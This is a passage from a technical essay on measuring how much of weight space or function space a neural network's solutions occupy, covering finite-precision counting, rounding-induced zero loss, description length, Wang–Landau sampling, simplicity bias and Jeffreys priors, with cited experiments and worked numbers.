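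Most of the improved models did better on one task and worse on others, so Gan and Isola combined them. In one test, they drew 5,000 random perturbations of a model with 7 billion weights, kept the ones that scored best on the training examples and chose each answer by a vote among them. Across several models and tasks, voting among the best 50 mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computation. Part of the improvement, as with some of the standard methods, came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

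Gan and Isola tested what pretraining contributes in a smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to continue curves, then drew 1,000 perturbations and looked for one that continued a straight line well. Without pretraining, the perturbations barely changed the network's output, and good solutions were far away. After pretraining on many kinds of curves, the perturbed networks produced many different continuations, some of them close to the line. After pretraining on straight lines only, the network was already nearly perfect, and the perturbations couldn't improve it.

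The target here is to improve an existing model, which is much easier than producing all of its abilities. Pretraining has already done most of the search by choosing the center of the sampling distribution. If one in a thousand samples around the pretrained weights succeeds, about 10 bits of selection remain for the second stage. That success rate doesn't make the combined result of both stages any more probable under the initialization distribution.

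## Counting weight settings at finite precision

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of binary digits, so a network has only finitely many possible weight settings. One can then measure a target by the fraction of settings it contains. But there is more than one way to count settings, and the results differ by many bits.

### Even grids and bit strings

The simplest count gives equal weight to every point of an even grid. Suppose the two weights a and b can each be any multiple of 1/16 from −8 up to, but not including, 8. Each has 256 possible values, so there are 65,536 settings. Writing a = i/16 and b = j/16 turns the condition ab = 1 into ij = 256, which has 12 solutions in this range. The zero-loss set therefore makes up 12/65,536 of the grid, which makes it 12.4 bits small, whereas under Lebesgue measure it was a null set.

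The tolerance band |ab − 1| ≤ 0.01 contains the 36 settings where ij is from 254 to 258. They make up 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ of all settings in the box, or 10.8 bits, which is close to the 10.6 bits calculated from area.

Each time we halve the grid step, the number of settings quadruples. The band keeps roughly the same share of them, and this share approaches the band's share of the area. But the number of exact solutions stays at 12, because only powers of two have reciprocals on a binary grid. The zero-loss set's share therefore falls by a factor of four, or two bits, with each halving, and in the limit the set again has measure zero.

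Whether exact solutions exist also depends on the target slope. If the target is 1.01 instead of 1, no setting is exact on this grid or any finer binary one, because 1.01 is not a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The best setting on the 1/16 grid misses the target by 0.0017. Yet the band of width 0.01 around 1.01 contains 48 settings, a third more than the band around 1, which has almost the same area, because the integers just above 256 happen to have more suitable divisors.

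Real networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which are not evenly spaced. A 32-bit float uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the position between one power of two and the next. There are therefore as many floats between 1 and 2 as between 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁹⁹. If every 32-bit string has equal probability, almost half the probability lies between −1 and 1, although the format extends to about 3 × 10³⁸. This is close to using Lebesgue measure on the logarithms of the weights' absolute values.

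For a typical a, the spacing between representable numbers determines what share of the strings for b put the slope in the band. If a is m times a power of two, with m between 1 and 2, about 0.04/m of the strings in one interval between powers of two do so. Averaging over m gives 0.04·ln 2, or 2.8 percent of the strings in one interval. Since there are 256 exponents and two signs, the share of all strings is about 0.028/512, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ after a small correction for the ends of the range.

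| Settings counted | Share in the band | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and −1 for each weight | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 8 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.8 |
| Infinitely fine even grid from −8 to 8 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.6 |
| 32-bit strings for values between −8 and 8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 17.6 |
| All 16-bit strings (half precision) | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.3 |
| All 32-bit strings | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.2 |
| All 64-bit strings | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 17.2 |

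Within the same box, the band's share is 7 bits smaller when we count strings than when we count grid points, because most strings represent numbers close to zero. When a is very small, b must lie outside the box for the pair to be in the band. Extending the range to the whole format includes those large values of b, so the band's share grows, whereas enlarging the box on an even grid shrinks it. The last three rows differ mainly in their number of exponent digits (5, 8 and 11). Each extra digit makes the share about one bit smaller here, even though the task is no harder.

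Bit strings have the advantage of describing what the machine can store. But people don't initialize networks by choosing every bit at random, and engineers choose a format's exponent range to suit many different programs.

### Exact zeros that come from rounding

Rounding also affects the computed loss. In 32-bit arithmetic the computer rounds the product ab, and for a typical a, about one value of b gives a computed slope of exactly 1, so the set of settings with zero computed loss is about 32 bits small. If the multiplication were exact, only the 510 pairs of powers of two would give a slope of exactly 1, and the set would be 55 bits small.

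*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains how rounding gives cross-entropy exact solutions where mathematically there are none. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum. If the correct class has a much higher logit than the others, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum after rounding. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and the computed loss is exactly 0.

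The margin m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, and the true loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). A format with p significant binary digits rounds 1 + e^(−m) to 1 once e^(−m) is below 2^(−p), which makes the computed loss zero. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) derives the resulting threshold, m > p·ln 2. This matches the thresholds in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026), which are about 5.5 for bfloat16, 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers.

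Because small losses round to zero, the number format sets a loss tolerance that nobody chose. In bfloat16, a true loss of 0.004 on an example counts as zero, while in 32-bit precision the cutoff is 6 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose a two-class model with weights a and b gives the correct class a logit of ab and the other class a logit of 0. In exact arithmetic its loss is never zero. But when a and b each range from −8 to 8, the computed loss is exactly zero on 35 percent of the area in bfloat16 (1.5 bits, taking −log₂ of the fraction), 19 percent in 32-bit precision (2.4 bits) and 5 percent in 64-bit precision (4.2 bits).

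The zero-loss set is also empty in this box if the program calculates the same loss more accurately. Barron and colleagues use a standard routine that computes ln(1 + x) accurately for small x, without first adding x to 1. The loss then stays positive until the exponentials become too small to represent, at a margin of about 88, and the largest margin in the box is only 64. So whether the same weights in the same format belong to the zero-loss set can depend on one line of code.

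These false zeros affect training because the gradient with respect to the correct logit also becomes zero. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without regularization. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss by scaling up its logits, and most of the gradient eventually points in that direction. The margins grow until rounding makes the gradient zero. Test accuracy stopped improving when this rounding began, which happened later when the softmax used 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. On small training sets, the rounding began before the network had generalized at all. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly let the networks generalize without regularization.

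Barron and colleagues found a more abrupt failure. The gradients of the wrong logits don't vanish at the threshold, so the updates become unbalanced, and the Adam optimizer can turn the remaining gradients into a very large step. On one arithmetic task, test accuracy fell from 61 to 23 percent when margins reached the 32-bit threshold. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85 percent.

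Whether a computed loss reaches exactly zero may depend more on the number format than on the network. A stated tolerance well above the rounding threshold gives a target that doesn't change with the code.

### Size as the length of a message

A target set's size in bits is also roughly the length of a message that specifies a weight setting in it. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a long list of random weight settings drawn from the reference measure. The sender transmits the position of the first setting on the list that lies in the target. If the target is B bits in size, meaning its reference measure is 2^-B, that position is typically around 2^B and takes about B bits to send.

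The bits-back argument also gives the same length. Naming one of the grid's 65,536 settings takes 16 bits, but the sender can choose any of the 36 in the band. That choice can carry log₂ 36, or 5.2, bits of an unrelated message, which the receiver recovers by seeing which setting arrived. Communicating a solution therefore takes a net 10.8 bits, which is the negative base-2 log of the band's fraction of the grid. Scherlis and Belrose use this argument in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* to interpret their volumes as description lengths.

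Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected flatness to short descriptions in 1997. They wrote about flat minima, which are large regions of weight space where the error stays similarly small. One can round the weights coarsely in such a region, so specifying them takes fewer digits. Urdshals and colleagues describe that work as an attempt to measure a trained network's complexity by description length, but note that the classical theory assumes that different weights always give different functions.

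Rounding each weight separately can waste many bits when this assumption fails. At a = b = 1, keeping the slope within 0.01 requires each weight to be within about 0.005 of its value, so each needs a cell of width 0.01. The range from −8 to 8 contains 1,600 such cells, so specifying one weight takes 10.6 bits. The pair takes 21.3 bits, twice as many as the band requires. The extra bits specify a position along the curve, though any position would do. At (4, ¼), which computes the same function, the pair takes 23.5 bits if both weights use the same cell width.

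Urdshals and colleagues relate rounding to the learning coefficient λ. If each of n weights is rounded to a grid of spacing h, a grid cell has volume hⁿ. They require this to be no larger than the volume of the tolerance band, which is roughly ε^λ. The number of bits per weight at which the two are equal is

bits per weight ≈ (λ/n) · log₂(1/ε).

This is only a rough guide, because a cell can have the right volume and still extend outside the band. In the two-weight model, a square with the same area as the band in our box has sides of 0.41. If the square is centered on (1, 1), it includes slopes from 0.63 to 1.45.

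The experiments used Pythia language models from many points during training. Each weight was capped at a maximum size, chosen to keep the loss low, and rounded to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. The critical number is the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, it rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98. The fits excluded checkpoints outside that part.

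The straight line is good evidence that the two quantities are related, but by the formula, the logarithm of the critical number should rise linearly with λ, not the number itself. The absolute values are also far apart. With λ = 500, 6.9 billion weights and ε = 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, while a grid with only two values already uses one bit per weight. The missing constants, the inaccurate estimates of λ and the separate rounding of each weight could all contribute to the difference. It would be risky to use these estimates to calculate how far a model can be compressed.

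### Why a network can be smaller than its own file

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that specifying a region around Pythia 31M's weights takes about 39 bits per weight under the initialization distribution. This is puzzling because 32 bits per weight, or about 1 billion bits in total, are enough to store the exact weights, and a whole region should take fewer bits to specify than a single setting within it.

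The two numbers use different measures. If all 32-bit strings are equally likely, a target set that contains at least one storable setting has a negative log probability of at most 32 bits per weight. The initialization distribution gives strings very unequal probabilities. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the probability of drawing a weight that rounds to a particular 32-bit number is about 2⁻²⁵ near 0.02 and about 2⁻⁴⁹ near 0.12, six standard deviations from zero. A code built for initial weights therefore needs many bits to transmit weights that training has moved far from zero.

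The method also tends to underestimate volumes, which raises the number of bits, so the true figure may be well below 39. We can't tell from the comparison with the file how much of the excess comes from each cause.

An equal mixture of two measures can limit the damage if one of them is badly chosen. Every target's share under the mixture is at least half its share under the more favorable measure, so the negative base-2 logarithm of its share is at most one bit larger. In terms of messages, the sender uses the extra bit to announce which code comes next. Mixing the initialization distribution with the count of 32-bit strings would therefore cap this logarithm at about 1 billion bits for the region around Pythia 31M, however far its weights have moved.

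### Volumes and program length

Description length also connects weight space with computer programs. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, compares Bayesian learning over networks with Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that averages the predictions of all programs, favoring those that have predicted well so far. In Bushnaq's version, all strings of T binary digits start out equally likely. This still favors simple programs, because if a program needs only C digits, the remaining T − C can take any value, so at least a fraction 2^(−C) of all strings run it. The unused digits have the same effect as weights that don't change a network's output.

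For networks, Bushnaq takes a box of weight settings and a reference setting w* in it. The region around w* contains every setting whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on all possible inputs. If this region is C bits small, then a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over the box satisfies, over N examples,

total error of the learner ≤ total error of w* + C + N·ε,

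with all errors in bits of cross-entropy. The proof is short. The learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is an average over the box. Ignoring everything outside the region can only lower this average. Inside the region, each network gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it, and the region makes up 2^(−C) of the box. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

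For instance, if some good predictor is 1,000 bits small, the learner's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 1,000 bits plus the tolerance term. Leaving the tolerance term aside, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per example over a million examples. The proof doesn't require new inputs to resemble the old ones, whereas the standard theorems about λ assume that all inputs come from the same distribution. However, it does require the networks in the region to agree with w* on every possible input rather than on average, which makes the region smaller. The bound applies to Bayesian averaging over all settings, so it doesn't directly cover a network found by gradient descent.

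How closely volume corresponds to program length is an open question. Bushnaq conjectures that predicting with programs is nearly as good as predicting with networks, because a program can simulate a network. The reverse, that predicting with networks is nearly as good as predicting with programs, is probably false in general. The definition of "network" used also includes families of polynomials, most of which can't simulate arbitrary programs. Bushnaq couldn't prove the reverse even for architectures that can, because it was difficult to keep unused weights from interfering with the simulated program whatever values they take.

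### Counting the settings at every level of loss

A realistic network has too many weight settings to check them all. Even with only two allowed values per weight, a network with 100 weights has about 10³⁰ settings. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) note in *Density of states in neural networks* that checking one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because almost every sample has one of the most common levels of loss.

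They instead use Wang–Landau sampling, a method from physics. It walks through the settings in a way that visits all levels of loss about equally often, and learns how many settings each level contains from the correction needed to do so. The steps are as follows:

1. Start with the same guess g(E) for the number of settings at every loss level E.
2. Propose a change, such as flipping the signs of a few weights, which would move the walk from level E to level E′.
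3. Accept it with probability g(E)/g(E′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Moves to levels that seem rarer always go ahead.
4. Multiply the guess for the level where the walk now is by a factor f, which is about 2.7 at first. This makes the walk less likely to return there.
5. When all levels have had a similar number of visits, replace f with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

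If one level has a million times as many settings as another, an unguided walk spends a million times as long at the larger level. The acceptance rule cancels this difference once g has the right proportions. The method yields only the ratios between counts, but if the walk covers every level, the absolute counts follow from the total number of settings, which is 2ⁿ for n binary weights.

Mele and colleagues counted how many weight settings give each loss in small networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, with loss measured as the number of misclassified examples. With one layer and two classes, reversing all the signs turns every right answer into a wrong one, so there are exactly as many perfect settings as perfectly wrong ones. The counts formed a bell curve around 50 percent error on random inputs, but fell almost linearly on either side of 50 percent on images of handwritten zeros and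 ones. With ten classes the symmetry disappears, and most settings have an error near 90 percent, the error rate of random guessing.

The data had a large effect on the size of the target. When the examples formed two clouds close together, nearly all settings misclassified about half of them. When the clouds were far apart, on opposite sides of the origin, most settings classified the examples either almost perfectly or almost entirely wrong. These two outcomes are equally common by symmetry, so nearly perfect classification then takes up between a quarter and a half of all settings, which makes it a target only one or two bits small. Swapping the labels of some examples moved the most common error rate back towards 50 percent. So even with the architecture and the reference measure fixed, whether a network's solutions are rare depends on the data.

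### How well the typical solution generalizes

Testing the volume hypothesis requires counting weight settings by both training and test performance. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, did this for a small ReLU network with continuous weights, where Wang–Landau sampling also works but estimates volumes instead of counts. Zhang restricted each weight to ±2/√W, where W is the number of units per layer. The task was to separate two intertwined spirals, with 20 training points from each.

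At the training losses that the Adam optimizer reached, the average solution by volume was right on 83 to 87 percent of test points, compared with 71 to 78 percent for the trained networks. Adding layers improved the typical solution, while adding units to each layer made it worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended the comparison to four tasks using molecular simulation methods from physics. The weight settings that filled the most volume generally did better on test data than those found by conventional training, especially in narrow networks.

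These results conflict with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD clearly beats guess and check. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference, since guess and check is feasible only for very small training sets and Yang and colleagues used larger ones. They tested this on image classifiers with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each equal to 1 or −1. This restriction also removes the problem of scale, because multiplying a layer by 2 would give weights that aren't allowed.

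The experiments used 30, 300 or 600 training images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Several Wang–Landau walks ran in parallel, each confined to its own range of accuracies, and occasionally exchanged weight settings where the ranges overlapped. The slowest run took 645 hours. The walks covered only the highest few levels of training accuracy and a limited range of test accuracies. This is enough to give the typical test accuracy of a perfect fit, but not the size of the target in bits.

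For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which stores continuous weights but uses only their signs in the network. The table shows test accuracies for the smallest of the three architectures.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical solution | Gradient descent on all images | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
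| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, gradient descent was ahead of the typical solution by 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 13.5 with 600. The gap also narrowed in most of the other comparisons, though not at every step. With more data, the range of likely test accuracies for random solutions became narrower too.

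But the conclusion depends on how one measures the gap. On MNIST, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The typical solution did not catch up in any of the experiments, so they show a trend that might lead to the results of Yang and colleagues but do not come close to reproducing them.

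The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the typical solution still did better in Zhang's experiment, which used only 40 data points. But that network had at most a few hundred weights, so the number of examples relative to the number of weights may matter more. Other differences, such as continuous weights, the choice of box and how carefully each group tuned its training, could also contribute. Contrary to Zhang's result, Pakman and colleagues found that doubling the number of hidden units improved the typical solution in five of six cases.

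### A small solution inside a large network

Counting also gives a simple theoretical reason why typical solutions generalize. Buzaglo and colleagues gave a proof of this kind in 2024 for networks whose weights take a finite number of values, assuming that a narrow "teacher" network generated the correct labels. As in Madhow and Wang's proof, a wider network can contain a copy of the teacher and leave most weights free.

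If a network has low loss whenever k of its weights take particular values, and each weight has Q equally likely values, then a random draw has low loss with probability at least Q^(−k). The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is therefore at most k·log₂ Q bits, however many free weights there are. For example, 1,000 prescribed weights with 16 possible values each give a bound of 4,000 bits, whether the network has ten thousand weights or a billion. The number of prescribed weights can grow with the width of the network, but more slowly than the total number of weights.

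Pakman and colleagues explain how this limits overfitting. If a random draw computes the teacher's function with probability p, guess and check tries at most about 1/p networks on average before it stops. It therefore chooses from an effective list of 1/p candidates, and the number of examples needed to rule out the bad ones grows with log(1/p). In the example above, the list has 2^4000 entries. A network that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs fits N independent examples with probability 0.9^N, so with about 26,000 examples, it is unlikely that any such network on the list fits them all.

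The bound depends on the precision of the weights. Storing the same 1,000 weights in 32 bits each instead of 4 raises it from 4,000 to 32,000 bits, even if the extra digits make no noticeable difference to the output. Counting all the settings close enough to the teacher's keeps those digits from raising the bound. Madhow and Wang do this with short intervals of continuous weights.

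## Measuring functions instead of weights

Many weight settings compute the same function, so one can instead ask what share of all functions fits the training data. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network doesn't change this share. But defining it still requires a measure on functions, and here too there are several candidates.

### Equal weight for every function

The simplest measure counts every function equally, which works if the list of functions is finite. Suppose each input is a string of seven binary digits and the output is 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, each with two possible outputs, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Training labels for k of the inputs fix k outputs and leave the others free. The fraction of functions that fit the labels is therefore 2^(−k), which makes the target k bits small.

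This result depends only on the number of labels. The target is equally small for every architecture, whether the labels follow a simple rule or come from coin flips. The measure also rules out generalization, so the volume hypothesis is false under it for every dataset. With 64 labels, 2^64 functions fit, one for each possible combination of outputs on the other 64 inputs. A randomly chosen fitting function gets half of those inputs right on average, and only about one in 220 billion gets 58 or more right.

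### The distribution that random weights induce

Drawing random weights also draws a random function. The parameter-function map takes each weight setting θ to the function f_θ that it computes, and the probability of a function f is that of all the settings that compute it:

P(f) = μ₀( all θ with f_θ = f ),

where μ₀ is the initialization distribution. Adding up P(f) over the functions that fit the training data gives the chance of drawing a fitting network at initialization. For this target, the number of bits is thus the same whether we look at weights or at functions, but looking at functions shows which of them take up the probability.

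In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated P(f), the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the function f, for inputs of seven binary digits. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, enough to compute almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, although even one repeat would be extremely unlikely if all functions were equally probable. The r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most frequent function therefore has a probability of about 1.1 percent, or 6.5 bits, compared with 128 bits if all functions were equally probable. Drawing the weights from Gaussian or uniform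 distributions of several widths gave almost the same result.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can reveal only about the first ten, so the rest of the estimate depends on the assumption that the pattern continues down to the rarest functions.

The frequent functions were also simple. The usual definition of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated it by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns one meets when reading a function's 128 outputs in order. All the functions with high probability had low complexity K, in line with the upper bound

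P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the parameter-function map but not on f. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. The bound comes from algorithmic information theory and covers many maps besides neural networks, provided that the map is itself simple to describe. It doesn't prove that a map favors some outputs over others, only that if it does, the frequent outputs must be simple. A simple function can still be rare.

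The size of the target under this measure also limits how badly a typical solution can generalize. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all N training examples, and let E be the average error of the random networks that do. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem by which, with a probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of examples,

−ln(1 − E) ≤ ( ln(1/P(U)) + ln(200·N) ) / (N − 1).

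When the target is B bits small and N is large, the error is therefore at most about 1 − 2^(−B/N), which depends only on the number of bits per example. Weighting every function equally gives one bit per example and a bound of about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. If the target for 10,000 examples is only 1,000 bits small, the bound is 6.8 percent.

### Whether training picks functions in these proportions

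The bound applies to random networks that fit the data. To extend it to trained networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the weights that fit the data close to uniformly. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether SGD finds functions about as often as random sampling would.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images and stopping once it classified them all correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images. In this experiment, those 100 answers are the function, so there are 2^100 possible functions, or about 10³⁰. They trained a million such networks from different random initial weights. For comparison, they sampled a million functions from the distribution produced by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the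 training data. Doing this directly is infeasible with 10,000 images, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of each sample, and each one's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. That is close agreement, since the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The SGD-trained networks misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images on average, and the random networks misclassified 1.61 percent.

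This appears to conflict with Peleg and Hein's result that SGD clearly beats guess and check, but Peleg and Hein used 16 images instead of 10,000. The main comparison by Mingard and colleagues also required outputs close to 1 or −1, whereas guess and check requires only the correct sign and so accepts networks that barely classify the training images correctly. Their other comparisons required only correct labels, but these needed a further approximation and showed looser agreement. Mingard and colleagues also couldn't measure how often SGD finds functions with many errors, because it found none in a million runs.

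The details of training also had some effect. The neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent on infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs. On a small set of radar measurements of the upper atmosphere, networks trained with Adam had an average error of 4.59 percent, compared with 5.41 percent for random ones. Mingard and colleagues therefore describe the initialization distribution as the main influence on which function training finds, with smaller corrections from the optimizer.

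### How strong the bias has to be

A preference for simple functions doesn't guarantee that a random network computes a simple one, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the probability of the whole group is proportional to

2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When α is 0.9, a function with 100 more bits of complexity than another is 2^90 times less likely, but all the functions at its level of complexity are together about 1,000 times more likely than those at the simpler level.

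Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias. The spread of the initial weights barely affects P(f) in a ReLU network, but with hyperbolic tangent units a larger spread pushes the network into a chaotic regime and weakens the bias. They used the same seven-digit inputs and a network with 10 layers of 40 units, and drew 100 million weight settings for each of several spreads from σ = 1 to σ = 8. They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted those 64 perfectly, and tested them on the rest.

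Networks that started with σ = 1 generalized much better than those with σ = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The networks with σ = 8 still had a strong simplicity bias, since their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, and training usually ended at a function more complex than the target. With σ = 1, random networks were spread almost evenly over levels of complexity.

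In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded all solutions above a chosen level of complexity. The error on new inputs grew steadily as they raised the limit for a learner that gives every fitting function equal weight. For the networks with σ = 1, the error hardly changed once the limit passed the target's complexity, because these networks rarely found complex solutions even though they could have.

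A larger σ also changes the gradients and the point where training starts, so poor generalization at σ = 8 doesn't by itself show that the measure is responsible. A better test is whether the measure predicts what training finds. A function with error rate e fits m random examples with probability (1 − e)^m. Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, then multiplied the average by the share of random networks at that level. The resulting prediction uses no information about the optimizer, yet it matched the main features of the trained networks' complexities for both values of σ, three target functions and several training set sizes.

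On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger σ and more layers also made generalization worse. Random networks produced more complex functions at the larger σ, but the prediction can't be repeated on systems this big. According to the 2025 paper, other influences are likely to matter in large models, especially feature learning, in which training changes the patterns that the inner layers respond to.

Simplicity may also be related to the size of the weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects a function's Kolmogorov complexity with the smallest weight norm at which a network can compute it. Given such a link, a bell curve over the weights, centered at zero, would favor simple functions even before counting the weight settings that compute them.

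### Infinitely wide networks

Giving every function equal weight fails when the outputs are real numbers and the functions have infinitely many degrees of freedom, because such a space has no useful counterpart of Lebesgue measure. A ball of radius 1 in an infinite-dimensional space contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ¼, centered halfway out along each of infinitely many perpendicular axes. Like Lebesgue measure, the counterpart would have to stay the same when a set moves, so all the small balls would have the same size. If that size were positive, the large ball would have infinite size. If it were zero, everything in the usual function spaces would have size zero, because countably many small balls can cover those spaces.

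Probability distributions avoid this problem because they don't have to treat all locations alike. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Networks with random weights approach a Gaussian process as they get wider, because each output is a sum over the units of the last hidden layer. If the weights are independent and suitably scaled, the sum of very many terms is approximately Gaussian.

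Suppose we want the outputs on k training inputs to be within δ of their targets, where y is the list of targets. The probability is about

(2δ)^k · exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y) / √( (2π)^k · det Σ ).

The first factor is the volume of the allowed outputs, which form a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 2δ. The rest is the density of the bell curve at the targets. Σ is a k × k table of how much the outputs at each pair of inputs vary together (their covariance) when the weights are redrawn, and det Σ is its determinant. The square root measures how widely the outputs spread, and a wider spread lowers the density at the center. The exponential lowers the density for targets that a random network is unlikely to produce. The formula is accurate when the density hardly changes across the cube and no output is an exact linear combination of the others.

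An exact fit again has probability zero. Halving δ quarters the squared-error loss and adds k bits, so the learning coefficient λ is k/2, as it was for a smooth surface with k constraints. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the cube contributes about 282,000 bits, and the density can raise or lower that total. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, and the target is still finite in size even though the network has infinitely many weights.

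A Gaussian process of this kind strongly favors functions that give similar inputs similar outputs. Suppose the outputs for two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, as might happen with two nearly identical images. The set of functions whose outputs are within 0.01 of the targets 1 and 1 is then 11.8 bits small, compared with 15.4 bits if the outputs were independent. For the targets 1 and −1, the set is about 155 bits small. If only the signs have to be right, the set is 1.1 bits small for two positive outputs and 5.5 bits small for a positive followed by a negative, whereas weighting every labeling equally would make both 2 bits small.

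Width changes the measure in the two-weight model too. With a and b drawn from bell curves with standard deviation 1, the slope has a 3.6 percent probability of falling within 0.01 of 0, about 14 times its probability of falling within 0.01 of 1. A network with W pairs of weights and slope (a₁b₁ + … + a_W·b_W)/√W computes the same family of straight lines, but as W grows, the distribution of its slope approaches a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The probabilities then approach 0.80 percent around slope 0 and 0.48 percent around slope 1, so the ratio falls from about 14 to less than 2.

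### A volume that doesn't depend on the coordinates

The last candidate keeps the weights but measures distance by how much the network's predictions change. The Fisher information matrix describes this change. For a model that gives probability p to the data, its entries are

I_ij(w) = average of (∂ log p/∂w_i) · (∂ log p/∂w_j),

with the average taken over data that the model itself would produce. The Jeffreys prior is the measure with density proportional to √det I(w). If we describe the weights in new coordinates, the square root changes by exactly the factor needed to offset the change in volume, so every set keeps its size.

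Using the Jeffreys density removes the discrepancy in the example by Lau and colleagues, where replacing a weight w by w⁸ changed the learning coefficient of one solution from 1/16 to 1/2. The Jeffreys density in w is proportional to w⁷, which is the same as a uniform density in w⁸, so both descriptions give 1/2. The result still depends on which inputs we average over.

Watanabe (2000), in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, compared the Jeffreys prior with priors whose density is positive everywhere, using the stochastic complexity, the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner assigns to the whole training set. After subtracting the contribution of noise in the data, its leading term for N examples is λ·ln N. With the Jeffreys prior, λ is at least half the number of weights, but with a positive prior it can be far smaller.

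For a network with one hidden layer, Watanabe gives a bound. Let the network have M inputs, K hidden units and L outputs, and suppose that K₀ of the hidden units would be enough to compute the true function. With a positive prior,

λ ≤ ½ · ( K₀·(M + L + 1) + (K − K₀)·min(M + 1, L) ).

A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,200 weights. If the true function needs only 3 hidden units, λ is at most 66.5, whereas half the number of weights is 600. With 10,000 examples, the leading term is then at most about 880 bits. Under the Jeffreys prior, λ is exactly 600 and the leading term is about 8,000 bits.

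Unnecessary units make λ small under a positive prior. If the weight leading out of a unit is zero, the weights leading into it can take any value, so a large region of weight space computes nearly the same function. Because changing these incoming weights doesn't affect the predictions, the determinant of the Fisher matrix is zero. The Jeffreys density is therefore zero exactly where a large network computes a small network's function, which cancels the advantage of the large volume around those settings.

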